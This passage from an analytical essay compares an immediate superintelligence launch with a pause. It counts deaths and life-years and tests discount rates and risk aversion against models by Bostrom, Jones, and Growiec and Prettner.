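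A pause could lead to fewer deaths than an immediate launch if the world used the time to shorten the lag. Governments could spend the ten years building factories, training staff and preparing faster trials. If this cut the lag after the delayed launch from ten years to five, 1,389 million people would die with the pause, compared with 1,432 million with an immediate launch. This assumes that an immediate launch would still have the full ten-year lag.

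If AI prevents only half of deaths, the pause becomes the better choice, because people keep dying after an immediate launch and so lose less by waiting. With no lag, the pause is better whenever AI prevents less than about 61% of ordinary deaths. Anyone who uses Barnett's figure of 680 million is therefore making a strong claim about medicine as well as a claim about AI risk. The medical claim is plausible if AI stops ageing, but much less plausible if AI mainly speeds up the kind of medical progress already under way.

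Fewer people might also die during the pause itself. Bostrom gives the example of people being confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, but gives no probability for it. A smaller improvement would be enough in the worked case, where the ten-year pause breaks even if deaths during it are 37% lower than expected. Even that would be hard to achieve with new treatments that still have to pass trials, so it would probably require a breakthrough early in the decade.

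Nanda preferred options that could bring many of the safety benefits of a full pause while still allowing much better biotechnology research. A government could restrict general-purpose systems and let medical AI continue. That would reduce the number of deaths caused by pausing, though an AI very good at designing viruses would itself be dangerous.

### What the count treats as equal

The main advantage of counting deaths is that anyone can check the result. Demographers measure the population and the death rate well, and a reader who disputes the catastrophe risk can replace it and quickly redo the sum. If the analyst counts deaths only up to the delayed launch, the method doesn't require estimating how long people would live after a success, which nobody can do with much confidence. It also counts every person equally, whatever their income, health or nationality, as does the value of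 a statistical life when an analyst applies one figure to everybody.

Treating every death alike also ignores its cause. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. A factory that gives people cancer has harmed them in a way that a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure has not. On this view, deaths in a catastrophe caused by launching AI should count for more than deaths from disease during a pause. Opponents of a pause can answer that a government that blocks medical progress is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating than like the retired scientist. But stopping the surgeon is much easier to defend if the operation might kill everyone in the hospital and not only the patient.

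This distinction doesn't need much weight to change the verdict. The pause causes 680 million extra deaths from ordinary causes and prevents 444 million expected deaths from AI, so it comes out ahead if each death from AI counts for more than about one and a half ordinary deaths.

The count also ignores age, although a catastrophe would kill people of every age and most of those who die during a pause would be old. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or over, compared with 17% in 1995. *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, a study of pandemic deaths by age, uses a standard life table in which someone who dies at 20 loses about 69 years and someone who dies at 80 loses about 13. By that measure, the death at 20 is more than five times as great a loss, although the study notes that this is not a judgment about whose life is worth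 more. Whether it would be fair to give the young priority is a separate dispute.

Barnett anticipated this objection. He argued that if AI could greatly extend human life, people who died of old age during a pause would lose about as many years of life as people killed in war. An 80-year-old who lived to receive a treatment that reversed ageing could expect as many more years as a 20-year-old. If the treatment never came, the 80-year-old would lose about 13 years by dying during the pause, and counting deaths would greatly exaggerate the loss.

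## Counting years of life

Counting life-years measures each death by the years the person would otherwise have lived. The analyst must therefore estimate how long people would live after a successful launch, which a count of deaths does not require. Bostrom's 2026 paper has the most detailed version of this calculation, starting from a simple choice and adding complications one at a time.

### Launching now or never

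Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine would reverse ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never changed, average remaining life would be one divided by the rate, or about 1,400 years.

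Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability *x*. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If medicine leaves ageing alone and adds only 20 years to the average life, the condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest tolerable risk falls to 33%.

The 97% figure follows directly from 1,400 being 35 times 40. It means that average remaining life would go up even at a 97% risk, which does not come close to showing that such a risk is acceptable. When a commenter complained that the 1,400 looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. He thinks it is conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. Using 10,000 years instead would only raise the threshold from 97% to 99.6%, but a much smaller number would lower it a great deal,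 as the 20-year case shows.

This calculation underlies Bostrom's comparison with risky heart surgery, though a patient can refuse an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay attacking Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence. He also doubts that expected life-years reflect what people want. He expects the average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

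Haggstrom offers no survey to support that guess, but he is right that people can prefer an option that gives them fewer expected years. For someone who wants only an ordinary lifespan, launching at a 10% risk simply cuts their expected 40 years to 36. Bostrom, replying to another critic, says that a patient also benefits from knowing the odds before deciding, and that one can work out the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide. That seems a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on the result without asking anyone.

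### Choosing a launch date

Never launching is an extreme alternative, and most proposals for a pause are about launching later. Bostrom's second model therefore allows the launch to happen at any time *t*, measured in years from now. The number of years that an average person alive today can expect is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Bostrom's model |
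|---|---|---|
| m₀ | Mortality hazard before the launch | 1/40, or 2.5% a year |
| m₁ | Mortality hazard after a successful launch | 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year |
| p₀ | Catastrophe risk if the launch happened today | From 1% to 99% |
| g | Fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | From 0% to 99% |
| r | The same rate of progress in continuous form, −ln(1 − g) | 0.105 when g is 10% |
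| e | The base of natural logarithms (ln) | 2.718 |

The first part of the formula is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. In the second part, e^(−m₀t) is the chance that they are still alive at launch, and 1 − p₀e^(−rt) is the chance that the launch succeeds. Dividing by m₁ multiplies these chances by the 1,400 years a person can expect to live after a success.

We can find the best date by asking whether it is worth waiting slightly longer. Let *p* be the catastrophe risk at the moment of deciding. Waiting reduces that risk at a rate of *r* × *p* a year. Going from certain catastrophe to certain success would be worth 1/m₁ years, or 1,400, so each percentage point of risk removed is worth 14 years. The person also lives through the wait itself. Against this, they die during the wait at a rate of m₀ a year and so miss a launch that had a 1 − *p* chance of giving them 1/m₁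 more years. The gains and losses are equal when

r × p / m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁, or p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The world should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it has fallen that far. Working out how long the risk takes to fall from p₀ gives Bostrom's formula for the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best delay is zero.

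The level of risk at which to launch doesn't depend on the starting risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the level is 18.6%. A world that starts at 20% reaches that level in about eight months, and a world that starts at 80% takes almost 14 years.

The best delay before launch is longest when safety progress is moderate, and shorter when it is very slow or very fast. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the deaths during each year of waiting outweigh the added safety, so the best delay is zero. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the added safety justifies waiting despite the deaths, and the best delay is 9.4 years. At 50% a year, the best delay is 3.9 years. At 90% a year it is only 1.7 years, because by then the risk is down to about 1% and more waiting would reduce it very little.

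A reader who recoded Bostrom's model found one error in his table of delays. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the correct answer is 31.4. The same reader also tested the effect of fairly mild concern for future generations by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, people would then wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect about 1,008 years of life.

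### The death rate in the model

A hazard of 2.5% a year is about three times the rate at which people currently die. In a population of 8.2 billion, it would mean 205 million deaths a year, or about 560,000 a day. Bostrom's own paper gives the actual figure as 170,000 a day.

The mismatch arises because he holds the risk of death constant over time, which gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. It also implies that 8% of people would live for more than another century even without superintelligence. The simplification does no harm when choosing between launching now and never launching, because only the average matters for that choice. But the choice of a launch date depends on how many people die during the wait, which the model greatly overstates.

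The formula gives very different answers with a hazard of 0.83%, the rate in the worked case. These are the best delays for an initial risk of 20%:

| Yearly safety progress | Best delay with a 2.5% hazard | Best delay with a 0.83% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 10.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 12.5 months |

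With 10% yearly safety progress, correcting the death rate lengthens the delay from eight months to about ten years. If launch is delayed 10.4 years instead of happening at once, the average person loses about 104 expected years at Bostrom's death rate but gains about 88 at the corrected, lower rate. The difference is much smaller when safety improves quickly, since few people die in a year or two at either rate.

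A constant death rate of 0.83% a year is not right either, because it implies that people would live another 120 years on average without superintelligence, three times the correct figure. The actual death rate of people now alive starts at about 0.8% and rises as they age. This rise makes little difference over ten years. The rule for when to stop waiting uses the death rate at the time of the decision, so a rise to 0.9% would shorten the best delay from about 10.4 years to 9.6. The rise would matter much more for a pause of several decades, by the end of which today's population would be dying at a rate closer to Bostrom's.

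Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on his numbers, and he is right that a simple model can be useful even when its inputs are rough. But his conclusion that delays should usually last less than a decade also depends on the death rate. It holds if safety research is fast, but if progress is around 10% a year, much longer waits become reasonable even for people who care only about their own lifespan.

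### The worked case

In the worked case, launching now gives each person 1,260 expected years. With the ten-year pause, the average person lives for 9.6 years before the launch, because some people die on the way. They have a 91.7% chance of reaching it and then a 95% chance of surviving it:

9.6 + 0.917 × 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,229 years.

Each person therefore loses about 31 expected years of life from the pause, or roughly 250 billion life-years across the population. Deaths during the wait subtract 104 years per person on average. The safer launch adds 64, and the years lived during the pause add almost 10.

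The life-year count agrees with the death count because, when success gives everyone 1,400 years regardless of age, nearly every death means losing the same number of years. The pause would have to cut the risk by 7.4 percentage points to break even in life-years and by 8.1 to break even in deaths.

The pause would look far worse with Bostrom's hazard. The average person would expect 1,045 years with the pause, and only 1,099 even if the launch in year ten were perfectly safe. At an initial risk of 10%, no ten-year pause could then be worthwhile, whatever researchers achieved during it.

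The verdict reverses if AI adds only 20 years to each life. Launching now gives 0.9 × 60 = 54 expected years. People who survive the pause are ten years older by the launch and have about 33 ordinary years left, so a success gives them 53. The pause then gives

9.6 + 0.917 × 0.95 × 53 = 56 years,

about two more than launching now. (Bostrom's formula would give 62, because it treats people at the launch as having 60 years ahead of them however long they have waited. That is reasonable if medicine makes everyone young again, but not if they go on ageing.)

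On the same assumptions, counting deaths still favours launching now. Suppose the new medicine postpones every death by exactly 20 years. Nobody would then die of ordinary causes in the ten years after an immediate launch, so the count to year ten would still be 820 million expected deaths without the pause and 1,056 million with it. The pause causes more deaths, but the people who die during it lose only the 20 years that the medicine would have added, while people killed by an immediate launch lose 60 years on average.

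The next table shows how the result changes as the benefit grows.

| What a successful launch gives | Expected years, launching now | Expected years, launching after ten years | Break-even risk cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 extra years | 54.0 | 55.9 | 1.1 points |
| 50 extra years | 81.0 | 82.0 | 3.6 points |
| 100 extra years | 126.0 | 125.6 | 5.3 points |
| 200 extra years | 216.0 | 212.7 | 6.5 points |
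| 1,400 years for everyone, whatever their age | 1,260.0 | 1,229.3 | 7.4 points |

The two options tie when success adds about 86 years of life. Treating diseases one at a time would probably not add that much, because people who escaped one disease of old age would soon get another. Measured in life-years, the result of the worked case therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence could slow or reverse ageing. An analyst who uses the 1,400-year figure is assuming that it could, and should state that assumption.

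The length of the pause also matters. With 1,400-year lives, reducing the risk from 10% to 5% is worth a wait of up to about seven years. A one-year pause that achieved this reduction would give each person 60 more expected years of life than launching now, while a ten-year pause would give 31 fewer.

### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at the same rate every year. In Bostrom's multiphase model, the rate depends on whether the dangerous system exists yet. Before it does, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know exactly what they will have to make safe. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall", which fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

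His main scenarios all assume that risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and then 2% a year indefinitely. He chose these numbers to illustrate the pattern, and no measurements support them.

If the system is available now and progress in the five-year phase is 5% a year, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. These results also include discounting, a better quality of life after success and some risk aversion. The same few lengths recur because progress slows at those points, and waiting that was worthwhile during the faster phase often stops being worthwhile once it ends.

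We can put Bostrom's rates of progress into the worked case while keeping its death rate and its 1,400-year lives:

| Pause after the system exists | Catastrophe risk at the launch | Expected years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1,260 |
| 3.6 months | 7.0% | 1,300 |
| 1.3 years | 5.2% | 1,314 |
| 6.3 years | 4.0% | 1,279 |
| 10 years | 3.8% | 1,245 |

A pause of 1.3 years achieves almost all of the five-point reduction that the worked case spreads over ten years, and it leaves people 54 years better off than an immediate launch. The remaining 8.7 years remove only about 1.5 more points, which is too little to make up for the deaths during that time. Nearly three-quarters of the gain comes in the first 3.6 months, which is encouraging because the leading developer might be able to pause that long without any agreement with its competitors.

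Bostrom also considers what to do if people can speed up development as well as delay deployment. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to build the system sooner and then pause, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For instance, if the system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it at once and wait 1.3 years before launching it, 3.7 years earlier than the default.

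One half of this advice is better supported than the other. The table below uses his 20% example, with risk falling by 5% a year during the five years before the system exists. It compares expected years of life at the death rate in the worked case and at the death rate he uses.

| Plan | 0.83% hazard | 2.5% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Build at once, then pause for 1.3 years | 1,241 | 1,215 |
| Build in five years, then pause for 1.3 years | 1,226 | 1,105 |
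| Build in five years and launch without a pause | 1,139 | 1,049 |
| Build at once and launch without a pause | 1,120 | 1,120 |

The pause is valuable in every comparison. Hurrying adds 110 years at Bostrom's hazard but only about 16 at the more realistic one, and those 16 years depend on the pause taking place. If developers hurried and then launched straight away, people would lose about 19 expected years compared with building the system more slowly. This is a real danger because a company that has just won the race may have rivals close behind and investors who want the system released. Using "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a reason to speed up therefore requires an explanation of what will make developers pause before launch.

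So far, decision-makers in the model have known how dangerous the system is. In a further version, Bostrom has them start out uncertain, with seven equally likely levels of risk from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A 10% risk is hard to tell from a 20% risk with these tests, but a system that is almost certain to kill everyone will usually fail repeatedly.

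With tests, the best plan is to decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years to just over five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because systems that keep passing can launch early. Expected welfare improves in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the tests he imagines being few and insensitive. A fixed-length pause, like the one in the worked case, gets this benefit only if someone is prepared to end it early or extend it.

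### If medicine advances without superintelligence

DaystarEld, a LessWrong user, objects that Bostrom never estimates the likelihood of a breakthrough against ageing, though he accepts that one could justify a much longer delay. The paper runs eight scenarios for safety research but treats life extension without superintelligence as a side calculation. DaystarEld thinks the main results therefore assume almost no chance of such life extension, which makes gambling on superintelligence look like the only way to avoid dying of old age.

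The objection is a good one, and it lowers the highest tolerable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching. If each person had a 10% chance of getting the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, life expectancy with no launch would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years, and the highest tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 87%. With a 50% chance, it would fall to 49%. These chances are illustrations, since neither Bostrom nor DaystarEld gives an estimate.

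DaystarEld also complains that the paper seems to take the point of view of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. That is unkind, but the paper's assumed 2.5% annual chance of dying gives it some support, since Americans face about that risk in their early seventies. Someone facing that risk has much more reason to hurry than the typical person alive today, who is about 30.

Bostrom also considers a case where the death rate falls to 1/1,400 a year as soon as the system exists, before anyone deploys it. If the system is available now, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a 50% risk and from 6.3 to 18 years for an 80% risk. Discounting shortens these pauses. If we count life-years without discounting, m₀ and m₁ become equal, and the risk at which to launch falls to zero. Another year of waiting then adds to life expectancy as long as safety research makes any progress, so people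 who no longer aged would need some other reason to launch, such as wanting a better life sooner.

A ten-year pause is less sensitive to this, because the treatments matter only if they arrive in time to save people who would otherwise die in those ten years. In the worked case with 1,400-year lives, the pause breaks even if deaths during it are about 28% lower than expected. A cure for ageing in year 25 would not change that comparison, though it could make a 30-year pause much more attractive.

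In reply to critics, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He added that such progress has been slow so far and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, which he sees as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. The death rate could also rise if nearly superintelligent systems made it easier to build bioweapons or helped to start a major war. Doubling the death rate in his model, to 5% a year, shortens the best pause for a 20% risk from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

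## Discounting later years and allowing for risk aversion

A plain count of life-years gives a person's 1,300th year the same weight as their next one. In the worked case, most of the gain from a successful launch is centuries away. An analyst who gives distant years less weight, or who thinks a life's value grows more slowly than its length, can therefore reach a different conclusion from the same inputs.

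### What belongs in a discount rate

Economists often roll several things into one discount rate. Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. People may also discount a benefit because they might die before it arrives. And they may discount money because they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. Leaving survival aside, the textbook formula for money is

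discount rate = pure time preference + curvature × growth of income.

Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. At a curvature of 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of another dollar to them, and at 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. With a pure time preference of 1%, a curvature of 1.5 and income growth of 2%, the discount rate for money is 4%. Years of life are discounted at only 1%, because getting richer doesn't make being alive less valuable.

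Bostrom discounts only for pure time preference, since his model already accounts for the risk of dying. That is the right approach, but pure time preference is hard to isolate. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares waiting decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, reports that biologists who study life histories derive the whole discount rate from the risk of death and population growth. On this account, impatience is a sensible response to circumstances and need not be a taste.

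An analyst who infers a discount rate from people's behaviour may therefore count their mortality twice. Suppose people act as if they discount at 3%, and 0.8 percentage points of that reflect their own chance of dying. The model should then use only the remaining 2.2%. In the worked case, lowering the rate from 3% to 2.2% turns a tie into a slight advantage for launching now.

### Discounting the worked case

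If ρ is the discount rate and m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, the remaining life after success is worth 1/(ρ + m₁) discounted years. That is 1,400 years with no discounting and about 33 at a 3% rate, where 95% of the value comes from the first century. At 3%, increasing the lifespan from 1,400 years to 10,000 would add less than one discounted year, so the choice between those lifespans hardly matters at that rate.

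Discounting also greatly lowers the highest tolerable risk when the choice is between launching now and never launching. With Bostrom's death rates, the 40 years that people have left without superintelligence shrink only to 18, because they come soon. A successful launch would give them 33 discounted years, so the highest tolerable risk is 1 − 18/33, or about 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

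Even 44% is probably too high, because Bostrom's constant death rate puts too many deaths in the early years, which count most under discounting. If people's remaining lifespans were instead spread evenly between zero and 80 years, the average would still be 40 years, but the highest tolerable risk would be 36%.

The ten-year pause gives these results:

| Discount rate | Discounted years, launching now | Discounted years, launching after ten years | Break-even risk cut |
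|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,260 | 1,229 | 7.4 points |
| 1.5% | 57.3 | 56.6 | 6.3 points |
| 3% | 29.3 | 29.3 | 5.0 points |
| 5% | 17.7 | 18.0 | 2.8 points |

Discounting helps the case for the pause because it gives more relative weight to the ten years before the launch. Nearly everyone lives through those years if the world waits, whereas an immediate launch has a 10% chance of taking them away. They make up less than 1% of the total for the pause without discounting, but 28% at a 3% discount rate.

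The gaps between the two options are small. At 5%, the pause is ahead by about three discounted months, so it isn't a clear winner. The break-even cut is more informative, and it falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom row.

These results use the worked case's death rate. With Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, launching now would still be better at every discount rate in the table. But discounting does push back the best launch date given by his formula. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years at his death rate, and from 10.4 years to 12.6 at the worked case's lower rate. The effect can reverse if life after the launch is much better than life today, since impatient people then want the better life sooner.

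All of this assumes a constant yearly rate. People often discount the next few minutes far more steeply than the distant future, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. A constant rate would explain the hesitation only if it were around 50% a minute. A government with the same habit could sincerely plan to launch in ten years and then put it off again when the date came.

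### Whether health and money need the same rate

Health economists have long disagreed about whether to discount health at the same rate as money. The main argument for a single rate is that using two can make it look sensible to postpone treatment forever. Suppose a health service can save one life-year for $1,000, money earns 3% a year and life-years are not discounted. If the service invested the $1,000 for ten years, it would have about $1,340, enough to save 1.34 life-years. Waiting another ten years would then look better for the same reason, so the service would never treat anyone.

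The argument assumes that the cost of saving a life-year stays the same and that a health budget can be moved freely between years. Opponents of a single rate also point out that people pay more for health as they get richer. If the money value of a life-year grows by 2% a year, converting life-years to money and discounting at 4% gives about the same result as discounting the life-years themselves at 2%. Part of the dispute is therefore only about which unit to discount. But discounting the life-years themselves at 4% would be a mistake, because it leaves out the growth in their value.

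That mistake would change which option comes out ahead. At 4%, pausing gives 22.3 discounted years and launching now gives 22.1, but at 2%, launching now gives 43.4 and pausing gives 43.1. Anyone using a rate from government guidance should check whether it was meant for money or for health, and whether it already accounts for rising incomes or some risk of disaster.

### Gambling with a lifespan

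Few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them immediately. Bostrom expects many would refuse even if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year of life. Without these bonuses, the flip gives the same expected number of years as refusing, so either bonus makes it favorable in expectation. Someone who still refuses must value the years they already have more than the ones they might gain.

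Bostrom represents this with a standard formula called constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. A life of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years has the value

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where γ (gamma) sets the strength of the aversion. At zero, every year counts the same. Bostrom's main value is 0.26, at which doubling a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. A person with this attitude would want at least a 60% chance of heads before flipping the coin, or a prize of more than two and a half times their remaining life on a fair one.

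The figure comes from health economists' studies of how people value different lengths of life. Bostrom cites Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), who fitted curves of this kind, and Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006), who found that a power curve like the one above predicted best overall. Estimates of the exponent, 1 − γ, typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85, and Bostrom uses 0.74.

Those estimates concern ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years is a large extrapolation. They may also partly reflect impatience. Someone with 40 years left who discounts at 3% but is otherwise indifferent to risk would also refuse the coin flip, because it offers an average of about 15 discounted years, fewer than the 23 they already have. Applying Bostrom's curve to years he has already discounted could therefore count that impatience twice.

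His model also treats two kinds of death differently. It averages ordinary deaths into the length of life before applying the curve, so an 8.3% chance of dying during the pause becomes a somewhat shorter life for everyone. A catastrophe remains a gamble, and the curve penalises it in full. This favours waiting. The alternative is to apply the curve to each person's actual lifespan, whatever kills them. The break-even cuts in the worked case are then quite different:

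| Treatment of risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| No risk aversion | 7.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Risk aversion about catastrophe only (Bostrom's method) | 5.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Risk aversion about every death | 7.2 points | 2.9 points |

Without discounting, risk aversion makes little difference if it covers every death. Both options risk losing almost all of a very long life, and a cautious person dislikes dying of a heart attack in year four as much as dying in an AI catastrophe. At a 3% discount rate, the value of the very long life is small enough for the ten years of ordinary life to matter, and both versions favour the pause.

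Bostrom's method could be defended as describing society's aversion to risk, rather than an individual's. But the parameter should then come from evidence about attitudes to extinction, and the 0.26 comes from people's choices about their own lives. The two attitudes may differ because ordinary deaths come at a predictable rate and leave survivors, while a catastrophe kills everyone at once. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue along these lines in *The Economics of p(doom)* that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk death, because people can offset individual deaths by having children.

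The shape of the curve also matters. Bostrom tries an exponential curve, which makes people more cautious as the stakes grow. He sets it to match his main curve for a prize of about 65 discounted years, and the two curves give broadly similar launch dates for that prize. If we used the same exponential curve for 1,400 undiscounted years, it would be nearly flat by the end. With Bostrom's treatment of ordinary deaths, the pause would then be worthwhile even if it didn't reduce the risk at all.

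### Risk aversion over income

Economists more often apply this kind of curve to yearly income or consumption than to the length of life. Jones does so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023 working paper, published in a journal in December 2024) to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. His γ is the curvature described earlier, so his values of 1, 2 and 3 are not comparable with Bostrom's 0.26.

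In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. A planner should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction equals the 10% gain in consumption. A year of an American's life is now worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption, so the planner should run AI at first.

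How long the planner keeps accepting the risk of extinction depends on the curvature of the utility function. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before the planner stops. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility.

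A second model is closer to a launch. The planner either adopts AI, with a single immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for different benefits:

| Benefit of AI | Curvature just above 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption grows 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
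| Consumption becomes infinite at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When curvature is above 1, a year of life can only get so good, however rich a person is. Americans are already fairly close to that ceiling in this model, which is why infinite wealth is worth so little extra risk. The ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer life, which Jones describes as "in the same units" as extinction risk because both change the number of years people live. Halving the death rate lowers the planner's total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of welfare a third more valuable and is enough on its own to justify a 25% extinction risk.

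Jones doesn't model a pause, though he notes that waiting might be best if the risk can be lowered. We can add one by putting the risks in the worked case into his second model, with a curvature of 2 and the welfare of never launching set at 100:

| Choice | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 100 | 100 |
| Launch now at 10% risk | 94.6 | 126.8 |
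| Launch after ten years at 5% risk | 99.1 | 127.0 |

If AI only makes people richer, launching after a pause is far better than launching now, but never launching is better still. If AI also halves the death rate, launching at either time is much better than never launching, and pausing first is only slightly better than launching now. An analyst who expects AI to make people richer but barely lower the death rate therefore has a strong case for waiting, perhaps indefinitely.

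### Why later estimates of tolerable risk are lower

Growiec and Prettner obtain much lower figures from a similar model. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. With a 3% discount rate and a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%. It rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

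Part of the reason is that their AI raises consumption without lengthening anyone's life, as in the first row of Jones's table. But that can't explain why they accept a risk of only 0.001% at a curvature of 2 when Jones accepts 4.9%. The bigger reason is that they place a much higher value on being alive. Their results match a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If a year's consumption is $40,000, each year of life is worth over $17 million.

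If we value a year of life at six years of consumption and keep the rest of their model, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Their broader point still holds, because 16% is far below the 45% they find with logarithmic utility. But the claim that a sensible planner would reject a risk of even half a percent depends on a value of life that few economists would defend.

They also raise a problem for every model in this section. The formula uses one number for two different attitudes, how people feel about risk and how willing they are to have less now and more later. The people who decide whether to launch may also be a few company heads or political leaders whose careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk. For such people, logarithmic utility might be a better description of what will happen than of what should happen.

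Gan avoids choosing a curve by reporting catastrophe risk and the value of lost AI services separately. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers how much to pay to reduce the risk instead of how much risk to accept.

### The case for a zero rate on welfare

Many philosophers think the rate of pure time preference for welfare should be zero. A year of good health is as good for the person living it in 2126 as in 2026. At a rate of 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 20 deaths a century from now, or more than three million deaths in 500 years. It is hard to justify caring so much less about people because they were born later.

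The argument is weaker when the later years belong to the person making the choice. Someone who would rather have ten good years now than twenty in the distant future isn't wronging anybody, and an analyst who measures welfare by what people want has some reason to respect that preference. But *Why wait?* suggests that much of this impatience may come from the risk of dying. People who expected to live for 1,400 years might be far more patient, so their impatience today is a poor guide to how they would value those years.

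The usual technical objection to a zero discount rate is that it produces infinite totals. Growiec and Prettner note that, without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so any path with certain extinction is worse, however late the extinction comes. Some of their comparisons at very low discount rates are undefined because both options have infinite value. This is a problem for the total view but not for a count limited to people alive today, since they will all die eventually and their total years are finite.

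Even on the total view, a small risk of extinction each year can keep total future welfare finite. Growiec and Prettner show that a constant background risk works like an addition to the discount rate. An analyst with no pure time preference could therefore still discount future welfare by, say, 0.2% a year to allow for the risk of extinction.

A lower discount rate can make a planner more or less cautious about AI. Jones considers AI that delivers infinite consumption, with a curvature of 2. Lowering the discount rate cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction becomes a greater loss. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. His planner counts everyone alive in each year and holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example with a fixed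 number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

In the worked case, with a discount rate of zero, launching now is better if only people alive today count, and pausing is better if later generations count equally. At 3%, people alive today neither gain nor lose from the pause, so even a small concern for later generations justifies it.

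## Adjusting years for health and quality of life

In the worked case, at a 3% discount rate, launching now and launching after the ten-year pause both give people alive today 29.3 discounted years. This tie assumes that a year after the launch is no better than a year before it. If a successful launch cured dementia, chronic pain and depression, the pause would also harm people who survive it, because they would spend ten more years in worse health. The size of that harm depends on how the analyst scores quality of life, and health economists' scores allow for much less improvement than Bostrom's.

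### How a QALY is built

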